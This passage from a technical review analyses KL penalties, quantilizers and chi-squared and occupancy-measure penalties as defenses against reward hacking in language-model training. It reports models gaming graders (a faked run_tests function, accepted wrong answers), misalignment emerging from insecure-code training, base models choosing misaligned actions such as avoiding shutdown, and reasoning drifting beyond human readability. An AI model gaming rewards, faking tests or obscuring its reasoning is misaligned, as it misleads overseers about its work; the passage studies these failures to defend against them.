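A hack that the reference already produces often is a different problem. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied such a hack in a model small enough for them to calculate the probability of every possible answer. The model had to multiply two digits from 2 to 9, which gives 64 prompts, and answer with one of 100 two-digit strings. For each prompt, the checker accepted the correct answer and one designated wrong answer. They first trained the model, which has about 100,000 parameters, on a mixture that included some of these wrong answers. After this training, its accuracy was 0.441, and the wrong answer received on average 12.8% of the probability the model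 gave to the two accepted answers.

The KL optimum leaves that share unchanged, because both accepted answers earn the same reward. Ordinary training did change it, and whether it rose or fell depended on how many prompts had the same accepted wrong answer. Suppose the checker accepts "07" only for 6 × 8. Training makes "07" less likely on the other 63 prompts, and because all the prompts share one set of parameters, it becomes less likely for 6 × 8 too. If the checker accepts "07" on every prompt, training doesn't push its probability down on any of them.

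When each wrong answer worked on only one prompt, training without a penalty cut the hack's share from 12.8% to about 2.5%. When one wrong answer worked on all 64 prompts, the share averaged 16%, with large differences between runs, and at a higher learning rate it rose by 60 percentage points. Li and colleagues confirmed the explanation by giving each prompt its own copy of the network, after which the number of prompts the wrong answer worked on made almost no difference.

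Li and colleagues then added a KL penalty in the case where training had been suppressing the hack. Raising β to 0.3 returned the hack to its original share and cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. They conclude that the penalty has a drawback as a defense, since it holds the policy to the reference's mixture of honest and dishonest successes. That helps only if training would otherwise produce a worse mixture.

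The study's settings allow a rough calculation of where the lost accuracy went. In the starting model, 12.8% of the probability on accepted answers is on wrong ones, so removing only the rejected answers would give an accuracy of 0.872. About two-thirds of the loss therefore comes from keeping the hack's original share of accepted answers. The rest comes from rejected answers, which a β of 0.3 doesn't fully remove. The KL optimum would have an accuracy of about 0.82 by the same calculation, so training seems to have reached that optimum here, unlike in the programming experiment.

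The tiny model and planted errors limit how far the result generalizes. The sweep over β used a learning rate at which even the universal wrong answer gained little on average, so it did not test the penalty where it should help most. The suppression is also fragile, since at the highest learning rates training amplified even a wrong answer that worked on only one prompt.

### What a reference adds to stability and variety

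Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, asked whether training could do without a reference model and rely on an *entropy bonus*, an extra reward for spreading probability over many outputs. If H(π) is the policy's entropy and there are N possible texts, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{uniform})=\ln N-H(\pi)$$

Apart from an adjustment for length, an entropy bonus is a KL penalty whose reference is random text. Comparing it with a KL penalty that has a sensible reference can show what that reference contributes.

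The experiments used Pythia models of 1 and 2.8 billion parameters, trained to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4o-mini compared their summaries with human-written ones. Before reinforcement learning, the smaller model won 30% to 35% of comparisons, and well-behaved runs with a KL penalty raised this to between 50% and 55%. With an entropy bonus at the same learning rate, the model over-optimized its reward at every setting of the bonus. At a tenth of that learning rate, it won about half of its comparisons with or without the bonus. So for the 1-billion-parameter model, a lower learning rate worked almost as well as a KL penalty.

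For the larger model, every run without the KL penalty ended no better than the model it started from, even with the same number of steps and a twentieth of the learning rate that succeeded with the penalty. Tightening PPO's clipping range from 0.2 to as little as 0.0001 did not help. Entropy tended to rise in the runs that failed, so the entropy bonus was rewarding failure. Ziegler and colleagues similarly found in 2019 that a bonus for varied output produced gibberish.

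Çağatan and Akgün also found the KL penalty very sensitive to its weight. In their comparison, a successful run and one that over-optimized differed only in that weight. The right weight also varied from one model to another on the same data. The final divergence did not reliably indicate whether a model had collapsed. Without a KL penalty, the two Pythia models ended at almost the same distance from their references, but only the larger one collapsed.

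An earlier study, *SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023), measured how the penalty affects the variety of a model's answers, though it is often cited as showing that the penalty reduces hacking. It replaced reinforcement learning with repeated filtering. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best, and the first model trained on it. Without a KL term, the model earned the highest rewards but gave nearly the same answer to different questions. With a coefficient of 0.35, it earned slightly less reward, and its answers stayed almost as varied as the original model's.

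Mukobi and colleagues measured reward hacking by the similarity between answers, which indicates collapse under the definitions used here. Their KL term also runs in the opposite direction to RLHF's, from the reference to the policy. Divergence in that direction rises little when a rare output becomes common, so the term would probably have been a weak defense against a newly discovered exploit.

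In their sweep of coefficients from 0 to 0.5, the choice of reference model mattered as well as the strength of the penalty. When they started from an instruction-tuned model instead of the original one, a wider range of coefficients gave both high reward and varied answers. GPT-4 also ranked the resulting model highest of the eight they compared, while the version that started from the original model did poorly.

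### Why the results differ

How a policy finds an exploit depends partly on whether the reward rises before the exploit is complete. A judge that scores from 0 to 9 can reward each small step toward a hack, as in Kwa and colleagues' experiment, where every extra "the" raised the reward a little. The flawed programming grader gave no reward until the model had written a complete run_tests function. A penalty that slows learning has a good chance of keeping a policy from finding an exploit like that, but it only delays an exploit the policy can reach gradually.

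The penalty's effect also depends on how common the hack is under the reference model, because the penalty tends to restore the reference's proportions among outputs with equal rewards. The programming model never hacked in tests before training, so its proportions strongly favored legitimate solutions. The multiplication model started with a poor ratio of legitimate solutions to hacks, which the penalty preserved. Cohen and colleagues' silent teacher shows a related weakness, since their reference model readily continued a run of empty messages once it had begun.

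Values of β are hard to compare between studies because their effect depends on the scale of the reward and on whether the algorithm rescales it. The multiplication model's rewards were 0 or 1 without rescaling, so β = 0.3 guarantees that the optimal policy makes no answer more than 28 times as likely as before. A quantilizer with q of about 3.6% has the same guarantee. With β = 0.05 and the same rewards, the limit is 485 million, and with β = 0.1 and scores from 0 to 9, it has 40 digits. Of these penalties, only the one on the multiplication model was strong enough to give a useful bound like a quantilizer's, and it clearly reduced accuracy.

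Most of the studies compare policies after the same amount of training, not at the same KL divergence. A penalized policy has usually moved less from the reference model, and that alone may explain why it hacks less. In the programming experiment, a checkpoint of the unpenalized model from before it discovered the exploit would also have had no hacks, and it might have been more accurate than the penalized model. Zhao and colleagues don't report that comparison.

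### A better trade-off or a different point on it?

Gao and colleagues compared policies at equal divergence and found that the KL penalty produced no measurable improvement in true quality. In theory, the KL optimum has the highest proxy reward for its divergence, so a penalty should improve the trade-off between proxy reward and divergence, as it did in their experiment. But the objective doesn't include true quality, so whether the extra proxy reward brings higher true quality depends on the reward model's errors.

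The best evidence that a penalty can do more than slow training comes from the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, where slower training without a penalty still failed. But the runs compared were equally long, and stopping the unpenalized run early might also have worked. SuperHF's penalty improved the trade-off between reward and variety, but variety is not the same as true quality.

The multiplication study suggests that a penalty should improve the trade-off when training without one would favor a hack over honest solutions that earn the same reward. In that case, a penalty strong enough to restore the reference policy's proportions of hacks and honest solutions raises true quality without lowering the proxy reward. The universal wrong answer at a high learning rate meets this condition, so an experiment there would be a good test. If training would suppress the hack by itself, the same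 penalty does harm. Developers seldom know in advance which case they are in. Two alternatives to the penalty, gradient regularization and pessimistic reward models, are meant to steer training away from the reward model's errors instead of limiting how far the policy moves.

All of these experiments concern hacks that are common enough to measure. The quantilizer's bound was meant for rare and very harmful actions, and a test on a few hundred answers can't distinguish a policy that never takes such an action from one that takes it once in 10,000 answers. The programming model's hack rate of zero is encouraging for an exploit that would otherwise have appeared in half of its answers, but it is almost no evidence about rarer harms.

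## Does text close to the base model's mean human-like conduct?

A quantilizer's guarantee is useful only if its reference rarely causes harm. The earlier designs used a trusted person as the reference, while the KL penalty uses a language model. The old argument still applies only if the base model's text resembles what a careful, decent person would write, and if staying close to that text keeps a system's actions close to what such a person would do.

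### Many authors instead of one trusted person

A base model learns to continue every kind of document, which requires it to predict the people and characters who appear in them. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) note in *The Persona Selection Model* that these include real people, fictional characters, and real and fictional AI systems. In their view, later training mostly selects and refines one of these characters, the assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) points out that if training assembles the assistant from fragments of many speakers, its values come from whatever those fragments contain, including things nobody intended.

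Marks and colleagues also make the best case that the distribution is still broadly human. Trained assistants reuse the internal features that their base models learned for characters in text. In a version of GPT-4o that had learned to misbehave, for example, the feature with the most control over the misbehavior was also active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Marks and colleagues therefore expect dangerous behavior to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment rather than alien drives. Such behavior would be easier to anticipate and look for, but it would still be unsafe, since people with those traits do a great deal of harm.

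If a base model represents malicious authors accurately, a policy can imitate them while staying close to it. Suppose the base model writes as one such author with probability w in some context. A policy that always writes as that author has a KL divergence of at most ln(1/w) from the base model, however much it writes. If w is one in 1,000, the limit is 6.9 nats. Cohen and colleagues make an argument of the same form about an imitator's false hypotheses, but here the base model is accurate.

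Experiments suggest that training can cause this kind of switch. Researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, and the models then expressed a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who slips vulnerabilities into code is more likely to be malicious, so the training data are evidence of a malicious character. The broader misbehavior did not appear when researchers kept the same code but changed the prompts to ask for vulnerabilities.

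Fictional AIs may influence the assistant's conduct more than their share of the text suggests, because the assistant is an AI and the model draws on what people have written about AIs. Marks and colleagues began a reply for Claude Opus 4 with words about hiding a secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips", a standard goal in stories about AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that training had rewarded that goal.

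Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) tested this influence by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on different amounts and kinds of text about AI. They then asked the base models what an AI assistant would do in thousands of scenarios. Each scenario offered two actions, one of which was misaligned but useful for many goals, as avoiding shutdown would be. For two of the models, the training data included synthetic documents that matched some of the questions.

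| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added text on AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added text on AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would give 50%, so the 45% may partly reflect a small model's failure to tell the options apart. The differences between models are better evidence, and they show that a base model's safety depends on which texts its developers include. The effect persisted after identical fine-tuning. Even when prompted to behave well, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with good examples. Even 9% is far too high for a quantilizer's guarantee to be useful, since a 0.1-quantilizer could raise it to 90%.

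A base model trained on recent web text also partly imitates older language models that developers had already optimized for reward. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated from a sample of 5.1 million pages that 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share was 27.5% on the least connected sites and 11.6% on the most connected ones. Developers select their training text, so a particular model may have learned from much less AI text than these shares suggest. If the older models picked up bad habits in training, those habits become part of the next reference model.

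### Wording and plans

A contributor to an AI safety forum argued that the KL penalty works mostly from sentence to sentence. It prevents gibberish but does little to restrain a model's long-term plans, so the model can still write well-written paragraphs that lead naturally to the conclusion that it should cheat.

Taken literally, this is not how KL divergence over whole outputs works. Let z be the plan that a text y follows, such as solving a problem or faking the tests. The divergence splits exactly into two parts:

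$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(z)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y|z)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|z)\big)\Big]$$

The first part measures the change in plans, and the second measures the change in wording once the plan is fixed. Neither can be negative, so if the reference cheats once in 1,000 times, a policy that always cheats is at least 6.9 nats away, no matter how natural its text sounds. Approaching the cheat gradually doesn't lower this minimum. If the policy gets there through three choices, each of which the reference would make one time in 10, each choice adds 2.3 nats and the total is again 6.9.

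The contributor is right about the proportions, though. A change of plan adds divergence once, whereas a change of wording can add some at every token. Suppose a policy doubles its use of a common word, from 1% to 2% of tokens. This adds about 0.004 nats per token, or 7.8 nats over an answer of 2,000 tokens, so the penalty is larger for this change in wording than for a switch from honest work to constant cheating. With β at 0.05, the penalty for always cheating is only about 0.35 points. If passing earns 1 point, a policy that would otherwise fail still gains by cheating.

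Closeness in text also limits the change in real-world effects. If a given text has the same effects whichever policy wrote it, the divergence between the two policies' outcomes cannot exceed the divergence between their texts. But this limit is relative to what the reference policy's text would do in the same setting. A forum joke that tells beginners to delete all their files does little damage there because most readers recognize it, but the same line is destructive when an agent runs it as a command. Most human writing was harmless where people wrote it, which is weak evidence about what happens when software executes similar text.

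The penalty also measures only the outputs on which developers train. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a probability puzzle and a request for help with poisoning a city's water, and had the model continue the user's text at the point where the coin landed. In the model's continuations, the coin landed on the puzzle's side 88% of the time and on the other side 1%. Over many versions of the test, the base model typically gave each side about 50%. The assistant's preferences had affected predictions about a coin in someone else's text, and a penalty on the assistant's replies wouldn't count that change. This preference was harmless, but a harmful one could spread the same way.

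### Does reasoning text stay readable?

If a model writes out its reasoning in ordinary language, people can at least read a plan to cheat before the model carries it out. Recent reasoning models do not always do so. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, reproduce a passage of GPT-5's internal reasoning that breaks into fragments such as "Ear illusions." They also cite the developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, who reported that its reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. A penalty for mixing languages made it more readable but lowered performance. (Bilingual people mix languages too, so this may not be a departure from human writing.)

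Sullivan and Koller define *language drift* as the KL divergence from human text to the model's text, averaged over prompts, which is the opposite direction to the RLHF penalty. They prove that RLVR allows unlimited drift because a reward for the final answer does not depend on the reasoning. Fine-tuning on demonstrations, they show, keeps drift below a finite limit. They also prove that for any limit on drift, some looser limit would allow a higher reward. From this they conclude that developers cannot keep reasoning readable without giving up performance on the hardest tasks.

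That conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports. Suppose that people answer a question correctly half the time, and that a model reproduces their reasoning exactly but gives the correct answer 99% of the time. Its drift is 1.6 nats, rising to 2.8 nats at 99.9% and growing without limit as errors disappear, although the reasoning text never changes. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers. They reply that if the same reasoning leads people to wrong answers but a model to right ones, its words must have changed their meaning. Even so, the theorem does not show how much limiting drift would reduce reward, and they have not yet tested it.

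Their experiments are more informative about when drift happens. They trained three base models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics, using RLVR in some runs and demonstrations in others, with five random seeds for each model and method. The RLVR runs used DAPO, whose published recipe has no KL penalty. Three other small models then predicted each trained model's answer from part of its reasoning, without seeing the question. For Llama and Gemma, the reasoning was harder to follow after RLVR than after training on demonstrations, even at similar accuracy. Models trained from the same base with different seeds were also worse at following one another's reasoning after RLVR. For Qwen, the three outside models did about equally well with both kinds of reasoning.

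Sullivan and Koller attribute the difference to how much each model had to learn. The Qwen model could already solve many of the problems, and about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after it had answered. Llama and Gemma could solve very few and had to find new behavior. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning tends toward solutions near the original model, since a hard task may have no solution nearby. The models and the readers were small, and the drift was milder than in the GPT-5 passage. But if the explanation is right, reasoning will be least readable on the tasks where people find it hardest to check the answer by other means.

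A KL penalty should be well suited to keeping a model's reasoning close to ordinary language, because unusual wording adds divergence at every token. With β at only 0.001, reasoning that departs from the reference model by 0.1 nats per token for 10,000 tokens incurs a penalty of 1 point, as much as a correct answer earns under a pass/fail reward. At the same β, a model that always cheats where the reference cheats once in 1,000 times incurs a penalty of only 0.007 points. A penalty this weak could therefore plausibly preserve ordinary language while doing almost nothing to discourage cheating.

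Marks and colleagues are unsure whether reasoning will stay readable without such pressure. They expect it will if the model treats the reasoning as the assistant's own thoughts, but they see no particular reason for it to stay readable if the model treats it as a private calculation that helps produce the assistant's reply.

### How unlikely is the prompt?

Carey remarks in *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021) that a prompted language model is a quantilizer with a very low q. This remark would apply even to a base model that imitated only decent people.

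The definition of conditional probability shows where this q comes from. Let D be the distribution of human documents, x a prompt and y a continuation. Then

$$D(y\,|\,x)=\frac{D(x,y)}{D(x)}$$

Prompting with x keeps only the documents that begin with x and multiplies their probabilities by 1/D(x), so D(x) corresponds to q, the fraction a quantilizer keeps. If human text averages about 3 nats of surprise per token, a particular 50-token prompt has a probability of about one in 10⁶⁵. The quantilizer's bound would then allow harm to become 10⁶⁵ times more common, which is too loose to rule anything out.

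The bound is weak because it has to cover the worst possible prompt. Averaged over prompts by how often people write them, human continuations are exactly as harmful as human text as a whole. If one document in a million is harmful, then at most one prompt in 1,000, weighted by how often people write it, can lead to harm more than 0.1% of the time. So on typical human prompts, an accurate model of human text is about as safe as human text.

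However, developers and attackers choose their prompts for a purpose. An agent's context may consist of tool descriptions, program output and its own earlier messages, a combination that almost no one has ever written. Prompting the model to write as a good person does not remove the problem. Jermyn notes that the model might instead continue as someone who only believes himself to be good, because such a person would write the same opening.

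### Harm that takes many steps

MIRI concedes that quantilizers "behave poorly in repeated games". This matters most for agents, because the factor of 1/q compounds to (1/q)ᵏ over k choices. Even a very cautious quantilizer with q at 90%, which discards only the worst tenth of its options at each step, can make a 131-step sequence about a million times more likely than it is under the reference. To keep the factor below 10 for a 100-step task, q would have to be about 97.7%.

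Quantilizing over complete runs keeps the factor at 1/q however long the task is, but q then has to be much smaller. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the reference gets each one right 70% of the time, independently. It completes the whole task about once in 1,250 attempts. To succeed 90% of the time, a quantilizer over complete runs needs a maximum ratio of about 1,130. A quantilizer over single steps needs a ratio of only about 1.42 at each step, but over 20 steps these ratios also multiply to about 1,130. Successful runs are rare under the reference, so any method that makes them this common has to raise their probability by the same factor.

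Quantilizing over steps protects better against short mistakes than quantilizing over runs does. If a harm requires five particular actions, quantilizing over steps makes it at most about 5.8 times more likely, while quantilizing over runs could make it 1,130 times more likely. This advantage disappears when the harm needs as much coordination as the task itself. KL divergence also adds up over steps, so a 20-step run at 0.35 nats per step is 7 nats from the reference.

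A contributor to the forum where Carey posted worked out a quantilizer for tasks with many steps. It caps how much more time the agent spends in any state than the reference would, rather than comparing sequences of actions. If harm depends only on the current state and adds up over time, the usual bound on harm applies to the whole task, and an agent with a complete model of a small environment can compute the best policy efficiently. The approach would be hard to use with a language model, because its state includes everything in its context. Two long conversations almost never reach the same state, so capping states amounts to capping whole sequences.

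### The price of usefulness

Developers want a trained model because the base model fails too often at the tasks they care about. Making a rare success common requires a minimum divergence, and a KL budget large enough for that may also be large enough for a disaster. Suppose the reference succeeds at a task once in 1,000 attempts and developers want it to succeed 90% of the time. The smallest divergence that achieves this is

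$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.001}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.999}\approx 5.9\ \text{nats}$$

A quantilizer that ranks successes first reaches the same rate with a maximum ratio of 900. The table repeats the calculation for other tasks and gives the highest possible probability of a harm that the reference causes once in a million attempts. The figures are calculated from the definitions, not taken from published results.

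| Reference succeeds | Nats needed for 90% success | Harm possible with a KL budget of that size | Harm possible with a quantilizer that succeeds 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 10 | 1.8 | 16% | 9 in a million |
| 1 time in 100 | 3.8 | 32% | 90 in a million |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 5.9 | 48% | 900 in a million |
| 1 time in 10,000 | 8.0 | 62% | 0.9% |

The third column shows the most that the budget permits. A policy that uses all 5.9 nats to raise success to 90% cannot make the harm more common than that requires, and its maximum ratio is 900, the same as the quantilizer's. Training will find that policy if it reaches the KL optimum and the reward is exactly 1 for every success and 0 for every failure. But the proxy reward may be higher for the harmful output than for other successes, and then the same budget lets the policy produce the harmful output 48% of the time.

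Policies with the same success rate and the same KL divergence can also differ widely in harm. The quantilizer in the third row has a divergence of 6.8 nats and succeeds 90% of the time. If the harmful output counts as a success, as a faked test result would, another policy with the same divergence and success rate can produce it in about 20% of all attempts, compared with at most 0.09% for the quantilizer.

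The quantilizer's advantage shrinks as the task becomes harder for the reference. If the reference succeeds only once in a million attempts, any method needs a maximum ratio of at least 900,000 to succeed 90% of the time, and at that ratio an equally rare harm could also reach 90%. The guarantee is strongest for tasks the reference does fairly often, such as those that many people can do and have written about. For a task that almost nobody has done, staying close to human text gives little protection if the system must succeed often enough to be useful.

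## Can another measure of distance restore the quantilizer's guarantee?

A policy under a KL budget can succeed as often as a quantilizer with the same KL divergence and still do far more harm. Some researchers conclude that a policy should stay close to a reference, but that a KL penalty on individual actions is the wrong way to keep it there. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, measure distance differently and prove a lower bound on true utility. Other researchers change the reward or the learning algorithm instead. Any of these methods could replace a quantilizer only if it limited harms that the reward misses. It also matters whether the method still needs a safe reference, since a language model may not be one.

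### Reward hacking relative to a reference

Laidlaw and colleagues first define reward hacking as optimizing a proxy reward and ending up with lower true utility than a reference policy achieves. They count a reward as a proxy only if it correlates with true utility over the situations and actions that the reference policy ordinarily produces. This excludes a reward with its sign reversed, which gives terrible results when optimized but which nobody would have chosen as a proxy. By this definition, Ziegler and colleagues' accidental run with a reversed reward was not reward hacking, and neither is a mediocre result that still beats the reference policy.

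One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars share the road with human drivers. The designers want short commutes and use average speed as the proxy. Higher speeds go with shorter commutes in ordinary driving, but a policy trained on average speed learned to block the highway's on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp, so the correlation in ordinary driving was no evidence about what happens when cars block the ramps.

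Learned reward models can meet the definition too. If a reward model's mean squared error on the reference's outputs is at most 10% of the variance of true utility, its correlation with true utility is at least 0.9.

### A lower limit on true utility

The guarantee uses the *chi-squared divergence*, which averages the ratio of the two policies' probabilities, where KL divergence averages the log of that ratio:

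$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]-1$$

An output that becomes 100,000 times likelier enters the KL average as 11.5 and the chi-squared average as 100,000.

Let G_true and G_proxy be the policy's gains over the reference in true utility and proxy reward, each in standard deviations under the reference. If the correlation is r, then

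$$G_{\text{true}}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\Big(G_{\text{proxy}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

The proof rests on the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits how far the average of any quantity f can move when the policy changes:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[f]\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_{\mathrm{ref}}(f)\;\chi^2}$$

We rescale true utility and the proxy to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference, and define f as the proxy minus r times true utility, where r is their correlation. The variance of f is 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r². The left side of the inequality is then G_proxy − r G_true, and rearranging gives the theorem.

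For example, a 0.1-quantilizer has a chi-squared divergence of 9. If the proxy is normally distributed, the quantilizer raises it by about 1.76 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.9, the theorem guarantees that true utility rises by at least 0.5 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.8, the theorem allows a loss of up to 0.06 standard deviations, and with 0.5 a loss of up to 1.7.

The theorem suggests maximizing the proxy minus λ times the square root of the chi-squared divergence, where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1−r²). A weaker correlation makes λ larger, which keeps the policy closer to the reference. If training lifts the right side of the inequality above zero, developers know that true utility has risen, even though they haven't measured it. But Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which a better policy exists and the right side never rises above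 zero, partly because much of the variation in reward comes from the agent's starting situation. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework.

The weak point is r, the correlation between the proxy and true utility, because it has to account for everything the designers care about, including harms they have never seen. Suppose that true utility has a standard deviation of 1 across ordinary outputs, and that the proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with it. One in a million of the reference's outputs also does 1,000 points of harm, which the proxy doesn't measure. This harm adds about 1 to the variance of true utility, doubling it, and lowers the correlation to about 0.64. A test on 10,000 outputs has only a 1% chance of including the harm, so the developers would probably keep using 0.9.

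The guarantee is also relative to the reference. A policy with a positive limit is nearly optimal if the reference is, but if the reference is dangerous, the theorem guarantees only that the policy improves on it. A pessimistic imitator could help, because a policy's probability ratios relative to the trusted person can't exceed its ratios relative to the imitator.

### Between KL divergence and a maximum ratio

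Applying the same inequality to a cost gives a closer counterpart to the quantilizer's bound:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[c]+\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_{\mathrm{ref}}(c)\;\chi^2}$$

To use the chi-squared bound, a designer has to know that the cost has both a low average and a low variance under the reference. That is more than the quantilizer's bound requires but less than the KL version does. If the reference causes a harm of 1,000 points once in a million outputs, a chi-squared divergence of 9 allows an expected harm of about 3 points. A 0.1-quantilizer has the same divergence but allows only 0.01 points.

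The three measures always come in the same order:

$$\mathrm{KL}\;\le\;\ln(1+\chi^2)\;\le\;\ln(\text{maximum ratio})$$

The average of a log can't exceed the log of the average, and an average can't exceed the maximum. A quantilizer multiplies the probability of every output it keeps by the same factor, so the average log, the log of the average and the log of the maximum are all equal. The table adds a chi-squared limit to the earlier comparison of quantilizers and KL budgets. The harmful output is the same as before, one that the reference produces once in a million times. The new column is an original calculation and uses the chi-squared divergence of the quantilizer in each row.

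| Quantilizer's KL divergence, in nats | Limit on the maximum ratio | Limit on chi-squared | Limit on KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 in a million | 0.03% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 2.7 in a million | 0.13% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 148 in a million | 1.2% | 41% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 15% | 76% |

If the harmful output has probability p under the reference, a policy with a chi-squared budget of χ² can raise that probability to about p + √(χ²p). The square root of one in a million is one in a thousand, which is why the figures in the middle column are much worse than a quantilizer's but still much better than a KL budget's. A chi-squared limit also controls heavy-tailed errors, but only if their variance is finite.

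A chi-squared penalty compares better than a budget does. If developers subtract β times the divergence itself, and not its square root, the optimal policy is

$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}=\max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{r(y)-\nu}{2\beta}\Big)$$

where r(y) is the reward and ν makes the probabilities add up to one. The factor grows in proportion to the reward, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. Since the factors average 1 under the reference, the largest can't exceed 1 + R/(2β) if rewards span a range R. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, no output becomes more than 6 times likelier.

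A KL penalty needs a β of about 0.56 to guarantee the same limit of 6. Suppose the reward is pass/fail and the reference passes 10% of the time. The KL optimum with that guarantee passes 40% of the time, the chi-squared optimum passes 55%, and a quantilizer passes 60%. So with bounded rewards, a chi-squared penalty recovers most of what a quantilizer offers. It limits how often the policy causes harms that the reward misses, but only to a multiple of how often the reference causes them.

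### Counting where a policy ends up

Laidlaw and colleagues also change what the distance compares. A policy's *occupancy measure* gives the share of time it spends in each state s taking each action a:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t=s,\ a_t=a\}\Big]$$

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so earlier steps get more weight. The average reward per step depends only on the occupancy measure, so the theorem above holds for long tasks if χ² compares the two policies' occupancy measures.

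Small changes in action can add up to large changes in occupancy. In a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step acts much like the reference, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions, and at each one the reference policy has a one-in-100,000 chance of putting the system into a harmful state permanently. A new policy raises that chance to one in 1,000. This adds only 0.0036 nats of KL divergence per decision, but the share of time in the harmful state rises from 0.5% to 37%. The chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures is at least 26.

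Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty on the average divergence between action distributions can guarantee an improvement in true utility. The result covers KL, chi-squared and a broad family of other divergences, under any rescaling. In their counterexample, the new policy doubles a small chance of moving to a bad state. Making that chance smaller and the task longer shrinks the change in each decision, but the new policy still spends a substantially larger share of its time in the bad state than the old one.

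The theorem is about an average over time. Cohen and colleagues advise adding up the divergence over a whole run, which avoids some of this dilution. In the example above, the total is about 2.3 nats, which is large enough to notice.

For an ordinary chatbot, using occupancy changes nothing. Each prompt leads to one answer, so a policy's occupancy measure is just its distribution over prompts and answers. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the two KL divergences are also equal if each token counts as an action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. They expected the divergences to differ once developers trained language models to use tools over many turns. But as with capping the time spent in each state, using occupancy doesn't help if the state includes the whole conversation. Developers would have to compare states of the outside world, such as the files on a computer,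 and choose a description in which the harm is visible.

### Results in five environments

Nobody can compute occupancy measures exactly in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to tell the policy's states and actions from the reference's. They used its output to estimate the ratio between the two occupancy measures. The estimate is unlikely to be accurate for states missing from the samples because the reference rarely reaches them.

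They tested the method on the traffic and glucose simulators, a simulated pandemic, a small grid world and RLHF. The pandemic proxy ignores the political cost of restrictions. In the grid world, a robot should water tomatoes but gets extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. For RLHF, a small reward model was the proxy and a larger one stood in for true utility. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

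| Environment | Reference | No penalty | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | KL, occupancy | Chi-squared, occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
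| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions | same as actions |

Training without a penalty did disastrously in every environment. For glucose, switching from actions to occupancy accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and the choice between KL and chi-squared hardly mattered. For the tomatoes, chi-squared mattered more. In RLHF, the gap of 0.13 between the two penalties is smaller than the spread of 0.27 among the KL runs, though the chi-squared runs were more consistent.

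These figures overstate how well every penalty would do in practice, because they use whichever strength gave the best true reward, and a developer with only a proxy couldn't choose that way. But Laidlaw and colleagues found that chi-squared and occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of strengths, so a poor choice does less harm. Staying close to the reference policy also limited the true reward. In the pandemic simulator, a policy trained directly on the true reward scored −2.65, far above any penalized policy.

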